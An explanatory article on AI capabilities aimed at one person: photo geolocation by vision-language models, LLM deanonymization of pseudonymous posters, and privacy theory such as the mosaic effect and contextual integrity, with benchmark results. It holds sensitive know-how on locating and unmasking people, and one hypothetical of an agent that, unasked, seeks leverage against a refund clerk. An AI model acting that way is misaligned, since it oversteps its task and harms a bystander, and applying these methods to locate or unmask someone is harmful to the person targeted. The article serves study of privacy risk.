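# AI capabilities aimed at one individual as a category of risk

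## What it means for a capability to be aimed at one person

A person-targeted capability is an AI system's ability to locate, identify, profile or model one specific person. This is a working label, since no field has settled on a term. The person, called the target, is usually someone other than the user. Large language models can do some of this work alone, and agents, which are AI systems that search, read pages and run tools over many steps by themselves, can do more. They mostly use information that people put online for ordinary reasons.

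Petra, an invented example, is a school nurse who has epilepsy. She posts under a pseudonym in an epilepsy forum and once uploaded a photo of the view from her kitchen. A system can infer her town, and perhaps her street, from the photo. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* describes models that work out a location from the visible scene alone, so removing the GPS coordinates from the file does not help her much. A system might also work out her real name from two years of forum posts. An agent can then use her name to compile a record of her employer, her old addresses, her sister and the evening her running club meets. From that record and her own writing, a model can guess at things that aren't written on any page, such as whether she is short of money or how she would answer an email that seemed to come from the headteacher.

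| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | A photo or other material without coordinates | Where the target is, lives or was |
| Identifying (also deanonymization) | An anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or face | A real name |
| Profiling | A known person, often just a name and an employer | One record of facts from many places |
| Modelling | The target's writing, or facts about her | Unstated traits, or a simulation of her responses |

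The output of one operation can be the input of the next, as it is for Petra, but each can also be used alone. Someone who knows which street a photo shows can go there without learning the person's name.

### Three neighbouring problems

Mass surveillance starts without a target. With a geofence warrant, for example, police ask a company which phones were near a crime scene around the time of the crime, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) explains. The search starts from a place, and it has a target only once the police single out one phone and ask whose it is. The distinction is less clear when an attacker runs a cheap tool on ten thousand accounts in a row. Those still count as ten thousand person-targeted operations, since each run ends in a claim about one individual.

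Leakage of training data is a different fault, in which a user extracts a fact the model has memorized. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts personal exposure into three tiers by how much inference it takes, calls such risks endogenous and contrasts them with exogenous ones, where a model links and interprets public traces. Developers could remove every mention of Petra from a model's memory and leave the exogenous risk almost unchanged, because an agent reads the public pages afresh when someone asks.

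Bias in automated decisions harms people as members of a group. For instance, data brokers have sold a marketing category called "Rural everlasting" for older, less educated people with low net worth who live in the countryside. People in this category may miss out on discounts or offers, but nobody who uses it is looking for a particular person.

### Practical obscurity and the mosaic effect

Anyone who looked in the right place could have found each of the facts about Petra. For years that hardly mattered, because nobody would spend a week looking. This protection is called practical obscurity, which means that the facts are available but take a lot of work to find and combine.

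The phrase appears in a 1989 US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for whatever was already public record in one man's rap sheet, the bureau's summary of a person's arrests, charges and convictions. The Court ruled against them. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. He also noted that the government had spent money to compile the sheets, which suggests that the contents were not freely available before.

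Stevens also wrote that a compilation can affect privacy more than "the combined power of the bits of information contained within". This is the mosaic effect, or aggregation, and it differs from a saving in labour because a compilation can yield a fact that none of its pieces contains. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story of Ruth Gavison's in which a priest at a party lets slip that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Later a guest greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Neither man has said who the murderer is, but everyone at the party can now work it out. Petra's case is similar. Forum members know that someone using a pseudonym has epilepsy, and the parents at school know the nurse, but only the joined record links the diagnosis to her name.

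Judges have found the effect easier to recognize than to regulate. American courts traditionally ask whether each police step, taken alone, is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. In 2010 a federal appeals court instead considered 28 days of GPS tracking of one car together and held that the whole amounted to a search. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2012) accepted the concern behind that ruling but rejected its method. Kerr argued that courts would have to decide how long surveillance can last before it becomes a search and which kinds to add together, and that the technology would be obsolete by the time they did. Kerr preferred a rule that certain steps are always searches.

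The Supreme Court has since moved in both directions. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it treated seven days of phone location records, "considered in aggregate", as a search, according to *The Mosaic Theory’s Two Steps*. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), a geofence case, a few hours of location data were enough, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). That looks closer to the kind of rule Kerr wanted. These cases bind the police and not a private user with a chatbot, but Kerr's difficulty still applies, because any rule that permits one lookup and forbids a dossier must define when lookups become a dossier.

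### Contextual integrity

Practical obscurity explains why Petra was safe, but not why ending that obscurity would wrong her, given that she published the posts herself. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a reason. In this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy, and a flow is appropriate when it follows the legitimate norms of the setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship.

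A complete statement of a norm specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information flows. When Petra describes a seizure on the forum, she is both sender and subject, the recipients are people with the same illness, the type is medical, and the transmission principle is something like mutual support. If an agent sends the same post to her employer with her name attached, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle all change.

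Nissenbaum replies to the defence that "public is public" by arguing that ten people who each glimpse someone's shopping cart on a different day are not equivalent to one party who records and stores its contents. A camera in a public square also changes the situation, because the people in view can no longer see who is watching them.

Under the theory, a breach of an existing norm is presumed wrong but can be justified, because a ban on all breaches would condemn every new practice, including useful ones. The analyst weighs the interests of those affected, then ethical and political values, and then the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages health care whatever one thinks of their individual interest in secrecy.

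Inference is harder for the theory to handle. Nissenbaum discusses a department store that worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. The store held the purchase data lawfully, and on the prevailing view it could use whatever it inferred from that data. She argues that the norms for the inferred fact should apply, so a guess about pregnancy falls under the norms for pregnancy, not those for toiletries. This matters most for modelling. An employer who simulates Petra from her own work emails may not pass information to anyone new. Modelling is therefore a good argument for adding a sixth parameter, use, as Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

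### Naming people before language models

A few ordinary facts can single a person out. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census summaries to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) likely had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, five ZIP codes, two sexes and 100 years of birth dates give 365,000 possible combinations for only 54,805 registered voters. Sweeney bought the city's voter list for twenty dollars. It contained names and addresses alongside the same three fields, which many hospital datasets kept after removing names, so matching the two datasets on those fields could link a diagnosis to a named voter.

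The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle repeated the analysis on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

Demographic fields are only one way to identify someone in a dataset without names. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) scored every record by how well it matched a handful of ratings that an attacker might know, giving more weight to films few people had rated. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates up to fourteen days off, were enough to single out 99% of records. An attacker could learn these ratings by talking to a colleague or reading public reviews on IMDb. IMDb's terms restricted automated collection,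 so the pair's real-world test covered only a few dozen IMDb users, and they found convincing matches for two.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), looking back on *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, explain identification in terms of information. A yes-or-no fact that splits a population in half provides one bit, and 33 bits are enough to pick one person out of everyone alive. Sex provides about one bit, and the day and month of birth provide about eight and a half more.

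Both attacks needed structured data, such as birth dates or ratings, that could be matched between datasets. Petra's posts are ordinary text, so somebody has to read her complaint about the school's broken boiler and see that it narrows down where she works. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that pseudonymous accounts stayed mostly safe because identifying their owners required either structured data or a skilled investigator's time, which people spent only on high-value targets. Language models can do the investigator's reading cheaply.

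### Precision, recall and abstention

A person can be unique without being found. Precision and recall measure how well a system finds people. Suppose an attacker has ten pseudonymous accounts. Eight belong to people with a public professional page, so a correct match exists, and two belong to people without one. The system names someone for six accounts, gets five right, and gives no answer for the other four. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right, here five of six, or 83%. Recall is the share of findable people whom it correctly identifies, here five of eight, or 63%.

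The attacker can trade precision against recall. If the system requires stronger evidence before it returns a name, it might return only three names, all correct. Precision then rises to 100% and recall drops to 38%. Narayanan and Shmatikov used such a threshold, accepting a match only when the best candidate scored well above the second best.

A system's ability to abstain from naming anyone matters more when few accounts have a match. Suppose only ten accounts in a thousand have one. If the system wrongly names someone for 1% of the other 990, it produces about ten false names, so even if it finds all ten real matches, about half of the names it gives are wrong. A reported precision figure therefore means little without the share of accounts that had a match.

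Sweeney's later work shows that a person's record can be unique without anyone being able to put a name to it. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that 579 volunteers in a genome project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team put names to 241 of them, and 97% of those names matched the project's own records, counting nicknames as matches. Precision was therefore very high, while recall was about 40% if all 579 are counted as findable.

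### Who the adversary might be

The research usually assumes that the attacker is a stranger. Chen and colleagues assume one who starts with little more than the target's full name and affiliation, and who may want to harass her or trick her with a tailored message. Lermen and colleagues add a stalker who knows exactly who the victim is and wants to find her pseudonymous account. A former partner fits that description well. He already knows her turns of phrase, her illness and her sister's name, so he needs far less help from AI than a stranger would, and he may lack only a single fact, such as her new address.

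An employer has personnel files and may want information they leave out. Chen and colleagues' list of adversaries includes recruiters who screen candidates automatically and platforms that add outside data to their users' profiles. A state can demand records from companies and already employs analysts. This suggests that uplift, the amount an AI system adds to what someone could do with existing tools, is often larger for a stranger than for a state. But a state can apply it to many more people.

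The last candidate is the agent itself. An agent told to win a refund might, without being asked, look up the clerk handling the complaint and search for something to use against him. This example is hypothetical, and Chen and colleagues do not include such a case among their adversaries. The definition still covers it, because a target is whoever the search is about, whether or not a user asked for the search.

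### Two hard cases

A voter asks an agent to collect everything a senator has said and done about farm subsidies. The table above classes this as profiling, and the definition has to include it because the same skill would assemble a record on Petra. This use is unobjectionable, though, and Nissenbaum cites elected representatives' voting patterns as an example of information that constituents properly expect to have. If the voter then asks for the senator's home address or her children's school, the agent performs the same operation on a different type of information. So "person-targeted" describes what a system can do, and contextual integrity is one tool for the separate judgement of whether a particular use is wrong.

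Petra might also search for herself. Chen and colleagues built their profiling agent partly so that people could learn what a stranger would find about them. A report on Petra that goes only to her seems harmless, except for what it reveals about her sister. The definition still applies when the user is also the target, because the inputs and outputs are the same as when someone else runs the search. In practice, a former partner can type in her name and claim to be her, and the system usually has no way to check.

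## Locating: working out where a photo was taken

Platforms such as Facebook and Instagram strip GPS coordinates from the photos that other users see, so a stranger who wants to locate Petra's kitchen has to work from what the photo shows. This is called photo geolocation.

Computer scientists have built programs that work out where a photo was taken since at least 2008. Some compare a new photo with a database of photos with known coordinates and return the position of the closest match, while others divide the globe into cells and pick the most likely one. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, need no special training for the task. They learn what Californian licence plates and Korean shop signs look like during general training, and can use such details to work out a photo's location when asked.

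### What a model looks at

In *Mission*, Liu, Deng and colleagues sort the useful cues into four groups. Roads and their fittings, such as lane markings, signs and utility poles, follow national or regional standards, so they can narrow the location to a country or part of one. Soil, plants and terrain are clues to the climate. Vehicles offer clues to local wealth and weather, and building materials, shopfronts and graffiti can be specific to one district. As with the birth dates and ZIP codes in Sweeney's work, a combination of cues can be rare even if each cue is common.

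In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected the clues that three models mentioned when they placed photos of homes in the right metropolitan area, and sorted these clues into 102 categories. Regional styles, architecture, licence plates, street signs and rubbish bins were among the most frequent. The clues the models mentioned may differ from those that determined their answers.

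Models locate photos a little more accurately when they write out their reasoning before answering. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of photos that OpenAI's GPT-4o placed within 1 km from 20.7% to 23.2%. It can have a larger effect on whether a model answers. GPT-4o gave a usable address for only 13% of Luo and colleagues' photos. When the researchers had it work through the visual clues first, it answered 74% of the photos it had previously left unanswered, though it placed only 12% of them within about half a kilometre.

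### The o3 episode

This ability became widely known in April 2025, when users of OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, began posting its guesses. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that it had named the Californian beach in a photo that showed little more than sand, surf and a kite. Commenters suspected that the model had used hidden metadata or information from earlier chats.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to prevent the AI model o3 from relying on metadata or online copies of photos in his Astral Codex Ten post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. He re-saved screenshots of his pictures to clear the metadata, flipped them horizontally and, apart from one Street View scene, used old personal photos that were not online. Given a picture of a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, o3 named the right region and chose a point about 110 miles away. Given one of a flag planted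 among rocks in Nepal, it named the right trekking area to within a few kilometres.

The other results were worse. o3 placed a photo of a college dorm room in California in Ohio, although it correctly dated the picture to the early 2000s. It placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest, and mistook a photo of brown water in the Mekong for the Ganges. Alexander then gave it a full view of a Michigan house he had once rented, and o3 chose a suburb in Minnesota. So the model did better at locating a bare plain than a home, the kind of place a stalker would want to find.

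*Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, describes asking o3 to guess where he had taken a photo of a house, a road and some hills. He had taken it from a bar in a small town on the Californian coast. o3 spent more than six minutes cropping and enlarging parts of the picture, including a licence plate. Its first guess was about 200 miles off and its second was right. Willison later realized that o3 had access to his approximate location, which weakens that result, but o3 also gave convincing answers for his photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires.

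Alexander's readers ran their own tests, which he gathered in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader tried ten photos. The model located a resort in Costa Rica exactly and came within 1 km in Jerusalem, but it placed central Illinois in Japan and Buffalo, New York, in Wales. It placed another reader's Kyrgyzstan mountains in Colorado, and it often failed to locate Siberian streets unless a flag or some Russian text was visible. Alexander concluded that o3 was good at places tourists visit. People upload far more pictures of those places, so a model's training data probably includes more of them.

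### What cropping and search add

After first looking at a photo, an agent can crop it to enlarge details such as a plate or a sign. This may help because models, Willison suspects, take in images at quite low resolution, which would make such details illegible until enlarged. The agent can also search the web to check a shop name, or run a reverse image search, in which it submits the picture itself and reads the pages where similar pictures appear.

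These tools help less reliably than the o3 videos might suggest. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that rates how hard a photo is to locate, chooses a method, checks its answer and tries another method if the answer looks weak. They tested it on 1,000 Flickr photos, with o3 as the underlying model. Reverse image search alone raised city-level accuracy on difficult photos from 9.7% to 12.3%. On moderately difficult photos it lowered country-level accuracy from 60.1% to 50.9%, because pictures of similar-looking places misled the model. The paper's text reports a gain from cropping on difficult photos, but its results table shows a loss.

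The complete agent named the right country for 40.1% of difficult photos, against 35.5% for o3 alone, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 45.8% to 22.6%. For every hundred difficult photos, the agent answered about 23 more and got about five more right. Precision, the share of answers that were correct, fell from roughly 65% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues treat the fall in unknown answers as a greater privacy risk, and it is one for people whom the agent now finds, but the agent also gives more confident answers that name the wrong place.

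Training can improve an agent's judgement. *REVERSE* (2026) describes a model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, that learned which part of a picture to crop, what to search for and which results to trust. The paper reports that the model placed 48.3% of photos in a standard Flickr test within 25 km, about as many as models more than ten times its size.

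### What researchers measured in 2025

In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 61% of photos chosen to resemble social media posts within 1 km of their true location, but only 11.6% of street-level scenes sampled from around the world within 100 km. About 85% of the photos resembling social media posts contain some text, which probably explains much of the difference.

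None of those sets was designed around private life, so Luo and colleagues made DoxBench, a set of 500 iPhone photos they took in and around six Californian cities, including more than 100 staged scenes. The lowest of its three risk levels covers an identifiable person away from home, the middle level covers a home or the area right next to it with no identifiable person as the subject, and the highest covers an identifiable person at home. A separate group of photos shows the location only in reflections. It is modelled on a case in which a stalker found a Japanese singer that way.

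The researchers compared the models with 268 people recruited online, who could search the web but had little experience of the task. They placed 6% of photos within 564 metres of the true location, with a median error of 37 km. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7% within that distance, and its median error was 4.6 km on the photos it answered. With three guesses per photo, OpenAI's GPT-5 came within 564 metres on 22% of photos. Accuracy fell as the photos became more sensitive, by about 11 percentage points from the lowest risk level to the middle one and by about three more at the highest.

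Luo and colleagues also convert these errors into bits, with each extra bit roughly halving the area left to search. To calculate their measure, GLARE, they divide Earth's land area by π times the product of the median and mean errors, take the base-2 logarithm, multiply by the share of photos answered and add a small term for answering. Without the factor of 100 that they apply for display, the human guessers score about 13 bits and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 17.

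Liu and colleagues built ETHAN, a system that combines extra training on images with known locations and step-by-step reasoning. It placed 28.7% of test photos within 1 km of their true location and 59.2% within 25 km. It also won 85.4% of its matches in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Street View scene. The test set contained no indoor scenes, so it left out many of the pictures people take at home.

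*AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) introduced KoreaGEO, a test set of 1,080 street-level images of nine kinds of place, all in Korea. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the ten models tested, with 15.9% of its guesses within 1 km and 3.5% within 100 metres. Wang and colleagues then added captions. Vague captions about daily activities helped some models and confused others, but check-in-style captions, which gave away the location or the area around it, raised the share of Gemini's guesses within 1 km to 56.5%. People usually post photos with text, so tests on images alone may understate the risk.

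| Photos | Distance allowed | Best result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to social media posts, most with visible text | 1 km | 61% (GPT-4.1) |
| Outdoor scenes worldwide | 1 km | 28.7% (ETHAN) |
| DoxBench, including homes and selfies | 564 m | 19.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, one guess) |
| KoreaGEO, without captions | 1 km | 15.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

### How close is dangerous?

The 564-metre limit in DoxBench comes from California's privacy law, which treats location data as precise and sensitive if it places someone within a radius of 1,850 feet. A circle of that radius covers one square kilometre. A 1 km radius, which researchers call "street level", covers about three square kilometres, and a 25 km radius covers nearly 2,000. Liu and colleagues define "city level" as within 25 km, and Wang and colleagues as within 20 km. *VeilLens* (2026) uses 10 km and counts any guess within that distance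 as a privacy failure.

The same error in distance can expose some targets more than others, depending on how many homes are nearby. Three square kilometres of central Seoul contain thousands of homes, while the same area of farmland may contain one. An attacker who knows the neighbourhood can also go there and compare the view with the photo, so a guess that is off by 800 metres may still be enough to find the target's home.

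What the attacker already knows matters as much. A guess 10 km out is a serious leak if the attacker is a former partner who lacks only Petra's new address, but it would be of little use to a stranger with no other information. Even the right country could be enough for a government looking for someone in hiding. Liu and colleagues give the example of a human rights activist at a confidential meeting in a remote area, where a guess accurate to within a few kilometres could reveal the site.

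GeoGuessr scores, which many papers report, poorly reflect these differences. The usual formula is 5,000 × exp(−d/1,492), where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 1 km away earns 4,997 points and a guess 25 km away earns 4,917, so a model can improve from finding the right town to finding the right street with almost no change in its score.

### Results from 2026

The models in those 2025 studies are now old. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the newer comparisons, put 23 models into an offline copy of Street View where they could turn, zoom and move. On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world championship finals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 km. The comparison is rough because the players had one minute and a map, while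 the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

Opus 4.8 scored higher, at 4,646 points, when it could look around but not move. One spot with a full view was enough, and walking mostly used up steps. In a separate task, the five strongest models named the correct country 82% to 89% of the time but the correct street only 27% to 46% of the time. The street figures are based on only 11 questions. An attacker with a single photo would usually have less information, because he can't turn the camera to find a street sign.

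Mao and colleagues allowed web access in one experiment, again with mixed effects. It improved the results of only four of 13 models on the locations the researchers had chosen themselves. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly doubled its championship score because it no longer declined to guess. Gemini 3.5 Flash used its steps on searches and scored zero in all 42 rounds.

Whether models locate photos better than people do depends heavily on which people they are compared with. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, while the human comparison group's was 996 km. Every model in that test had a lower median error than the human group, but none of the models in Mao and colleagues' study matched championship GeoGuessr players. For uplift, the ordinary user is the more relevant comparison, because few stalkers are as skilled as those players.

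Many older benchmarks also understated what general models can do compared with specialized programs. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in four of five standard test sets, 56% to 98% of the images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that specialized programs train on or search. These programs could score well by recognizing a photographer's camera, habits and usual area. When the researchers removed the overlap from a street-view test, the leading specialized program's accuracy at naming the country fell from 74% to 47%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did not use that data, stayed at 66% and ranked first.

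Gemini 3.8 Flash located 24% of Flickr photos to within 1 km, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol located 17%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, managed 3%. That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of closed models, since this Qwen model dates from early 2025. In *GeoAgent*, the open-weight Gemma 3 27B beat Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 4.5 at naming cities, although Grainge and colleagues had recorded 0% for the same Gemma model at 1 km because it failed to give direct predictions. A low score can therefore result from a model not giving direct answers or from a badly matched test. Open-weight models also matter because a provider cannot monitor or withdraw a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

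The 2026 tests use different photos than DoxBench did, so they don't show how much the risk to someone photographed at home has changed since 2025.

### When a place becomes a fact about a person

A photo of a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower is the easiest kind to locate, but on its own it reveals almost nothing about anyone. In KoreaGEO, landmarks were the easiest places to locate to within a short distance, while homes and natural scenery were among the hardest. A benchmark that averages over all these categories measures knowledge of places, and most of the correct answers may not involve a targeted person.

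Someone can learn about Petra from a photo's location if they can connect her with the place at a known or likely time. If she posts a selfie from the Eiffel Tower this afternoon, a viewer learns where she is and that she isn't at home. Her location will be out of date by next week. A photo of the view from her kitchen doesn't show her, but it reveals where she returns every night, and that information stays accurate until she moves. Luo and colleagues draw the same distinction between transient and persistent risk, and they rank persistent risk as worse.

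Their ranking works for stalking, but it would put a photo of Petra outside an epilepsy clinic at the lowest level. Contextual integrity suggests a different order, because the location reveals medical information and she may have shared the photo only with people who already knew. A photo from a protest raises the same problem. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) names the surveillance of protesters and the tracking of people's movements as concerns.

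A series of photos can reveal more than any one of them, which is another example of the mosaic effect. Suppose Petra posts photos of a café on Monday mornings, a park after her running club and the view from her kitchen. The location estimated from each photo may cover several square kilometres, but the three together suggest where she lives and when she is out. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) warns that attackers could reconstruct a travel route in this way, using landmarks in place of missing geotags.

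Jiang and colleagues treat recognition of the photographer as a flaw in the test, which it is if the aim is to measure knowledge of places, but it could help an attacker. If Petra once posted other pictures with their locations attached, a program might match the kitchen photo to those and find her area without recognizing the street. Benchmarks that score each place separately cannot measure how much a person's whole collection of photos reveals.

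### Who is easier to find

Accuracy is uneven even within one country. Averaged over ten models, guesses fell within 20 km of the true location for 37.4% of KoreaGEO's urban images and 13.6% of its rural ones. Many errors placed photos from smaller cities in Seoul. Wang and colleagues measured this concentration with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of a model's guesses that name each city. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.06 bits, the same as if it had spread its guesses evenly over about 33 cities. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 1.91 bits, the same as for fewer than four. This tendency may explain some of the high accuracy in Seoul, because a model that guesses the capital by default will often be right about people who live there.

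Overall, visible text helped the models locate photos, and accuracy was higher for photos with foreign text, mostly in Latin script, than for those with Korean text. When the researchers covered the key text in 120 photos of commercial and recreational areas, accuracy fell substantially for nearly all the models. So a user can reduce the risk simply by covering such text, if she notices it.

The low scores for rural areas give residents some protection, but it may not last as developers train on more data. The starting points in Mao and colleagues' benchmark leave gaps in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, where Street View images are scarce or absent, so a good average score is weak evidence of the risk to people who live there.

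### Journalists, rescuers and police

Investigative journalists locate photos to check whether an event happened where someone claims it did. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes 500 geolocation tests that the research group Bellingcat ran in June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, but Google Lens, an image search tool that journalists already used, beat most of the language models. A typical chatbot therefore added little at the time for someone who knew how to use such tools. Grainge and colleagues also list disaster response, navigation and geography teaching among the benefits. A rescuer who has only a photo from a stranded person faces the same task as a stalker, and often needs the same precision.

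GeoSpy, a specialized geolocation program from the American company Graylark, shows how hard it is to separate investigators from stalkers. Heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* reports that the company ended public access after press coverage, and that some requests had come from people who wanted to stalk someone. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office bought access for criminal investigations.

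In Liu and colleagues' tests, GeoSpy placed 25.0% of photos within 1 km of where they were taken, and GPT-4o, a general model available to the public, placed 23.2%. This difference is smaller than GeoSpy's founder, Daniel Heinen, suggested when he told Silverman (*AI-enabled geolocation*, 2025) that using a language model for this work was like doing surgery with a chainsaw instead of a scalpel.

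## Identifying the person behind a text or a face

An attacker who has found Petra's street still doesn't know her name, and the epilepsy forum shows only her pseudonym. AI systems can identify the person behind an unsigned text or in an unlabelled picture in three ways. They can match facts the writer lets slip with facts about known people, recognize the writer's style, or compare the face with faces already linked to names.

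Each route depends on a different kind of public information about the target. Suppose Petra's school lists her on its website with a photo, and she has published almost nothing under her own name. A system could use her job and her face, but it would have little signed writing to compare with her posts.

### Matching the facts in a text

Lermen and colleagues divide matching into four steps: extract, search, reason and calibrate. In the first, a language model reads someone's posts, discards those that reveal nothing about the writer and condenses the rest into a short description. From Petra's posts it might keep her region, her job in a school, her epilepsy and her running, and leave out her cold in March.

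The search step compares this description with descriptions of many candidates. A model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the system picks the candidates with the nearest embeddings. This takes little compute even with tens of thousands of candidates, but it is imprecise. In one experiment, the nearest candidate was the right person about 60% of the time, and the nearest 15 included the right person about 80% of the time.

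In the reasoning step, a model therefore reads the shortlist and picks the best match or, in some versions, rejects them all. The calibration step then gives each match a confidence score, and the system returns a name only if the score is above a threshold. One version ranks the matches by comparing them in pairs. This version needs a large batch of targets, so it would help someone who wants to name thousands of people but not a stalker with one victim. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI providers can reliably block the four steps, because they all resemble ordinary uses such as summarizing and ranking.

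To test the method, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and the system had to find each person's account among about 89,000. A stalker trying to find a known person's anonymous account would face the same kind of task. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the people. Without the reasoning step it found 4.4%, and an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method found 0.1%.

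The comparison somewhat favors the language-model method, because the Netflix method was built for film ratings and here had to work from 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. In a second test, closer to the Netflix method's original purpose, the researchers gave both methods the film opinions that people had posted in different Reddit communities. At 99% precision, the language-model method found 2.8% of people and the Netflix method found none. At 90% precision, the language-model method found 3.1% of people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A long posting history is therefore a risk even if no single post reveals much.

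The task gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but only slowly. At 90% precision, recall in the LinkedIn test fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. If the trend continues, recall would be about 45% with a million.

### Agents on the open web

Many attackers have no list of candidates, so Lermen and colleagues also gave an agent a description of a person, based on that person's posts or interview, and let it search the web for a name. The largest test targeted 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew the right answers. They again removed direct identifiers first.

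| Targets | Number | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. (The Hacker News results add up to 337, and the paper does not account for the remaining user.) The agent found fewer of the people discussing careers, probably because many of them wrote about software jobs in general terms.

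The scientists had talked to an AI interviewer about how they used AI in their work, and Anthropic had published the transcripts with some details removed. Unlike the other targets, they had not revealed who they were, so the researchers had to check each proposed name by hand, and their best estimate is that nine were correct. The researchers had selected these 33 from 125 transcripts because the scientists talked about past research, which an agent can match with published papers. Nine is 27% of the 33 but only 7% of the 125.

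Lermen and colleagues warn that their edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn pages probably mention employers and projects more freely than people who are hiding. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* adds that the researchers did not try to identify truly pseudonymous posters, for ethical reasons. The 67% recall on Hacker News is therefore probably well above what an agent would achieve on people like Petra. The low cost matters even if recall is much lower. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that if someone's safety depends on nobody ever spending hours or days investigating them, "this security model is now broken".

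### When most targets cannot be found

Every Hacker News user in the test had a LinkedIn page for the agent to find, but many pseudonymous people have no public page that matches their posts.

Suppose an agent performs as it did on Hacker News, but is given 1,000 pseudonymous accounts, of which only 100 belong to people it could find at all. It would correctly name 67 of the 100 findable people (67%). In the test it gave a wrong name for 7.4% of targets (25 of 338), and at that rate it would give 74 wrong names across the 1,000 accounts. Its precision would then be 67 out of 141, or about 48%, compared with 90% in the test.

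Lermen and colleagues give the general formula, here with simpler letters:

Precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who can be found, R is recall, W is the share of findable targets who get a wrong name, and F is the share of unfindable targets who get any name. The illustration sets π to 10% and assumes F equals W, at 7.4%. The web test could not measure F because all its targets were findable. If the agent gave a name for 1% of unfindable targets, precision would be about 80%. If it did so for 20%, precision would be about 26%.

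The illustration keeps the threshold fixed and lets precision fall, while Lermen and colleagues keep precision at 90% and calculate how much recall the attacker loses. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, and tested the system on 5,000 people with a match among 10,000 candidates and 5,000 people without one. As matches become rarer, the attacker needs stronger evidence and recall falls, but it levels off at about 9%, even if only one target in 10,000 has a match. An attacker who is willing to leave most targets unnamed can therefore still be right about 90% of those he names.

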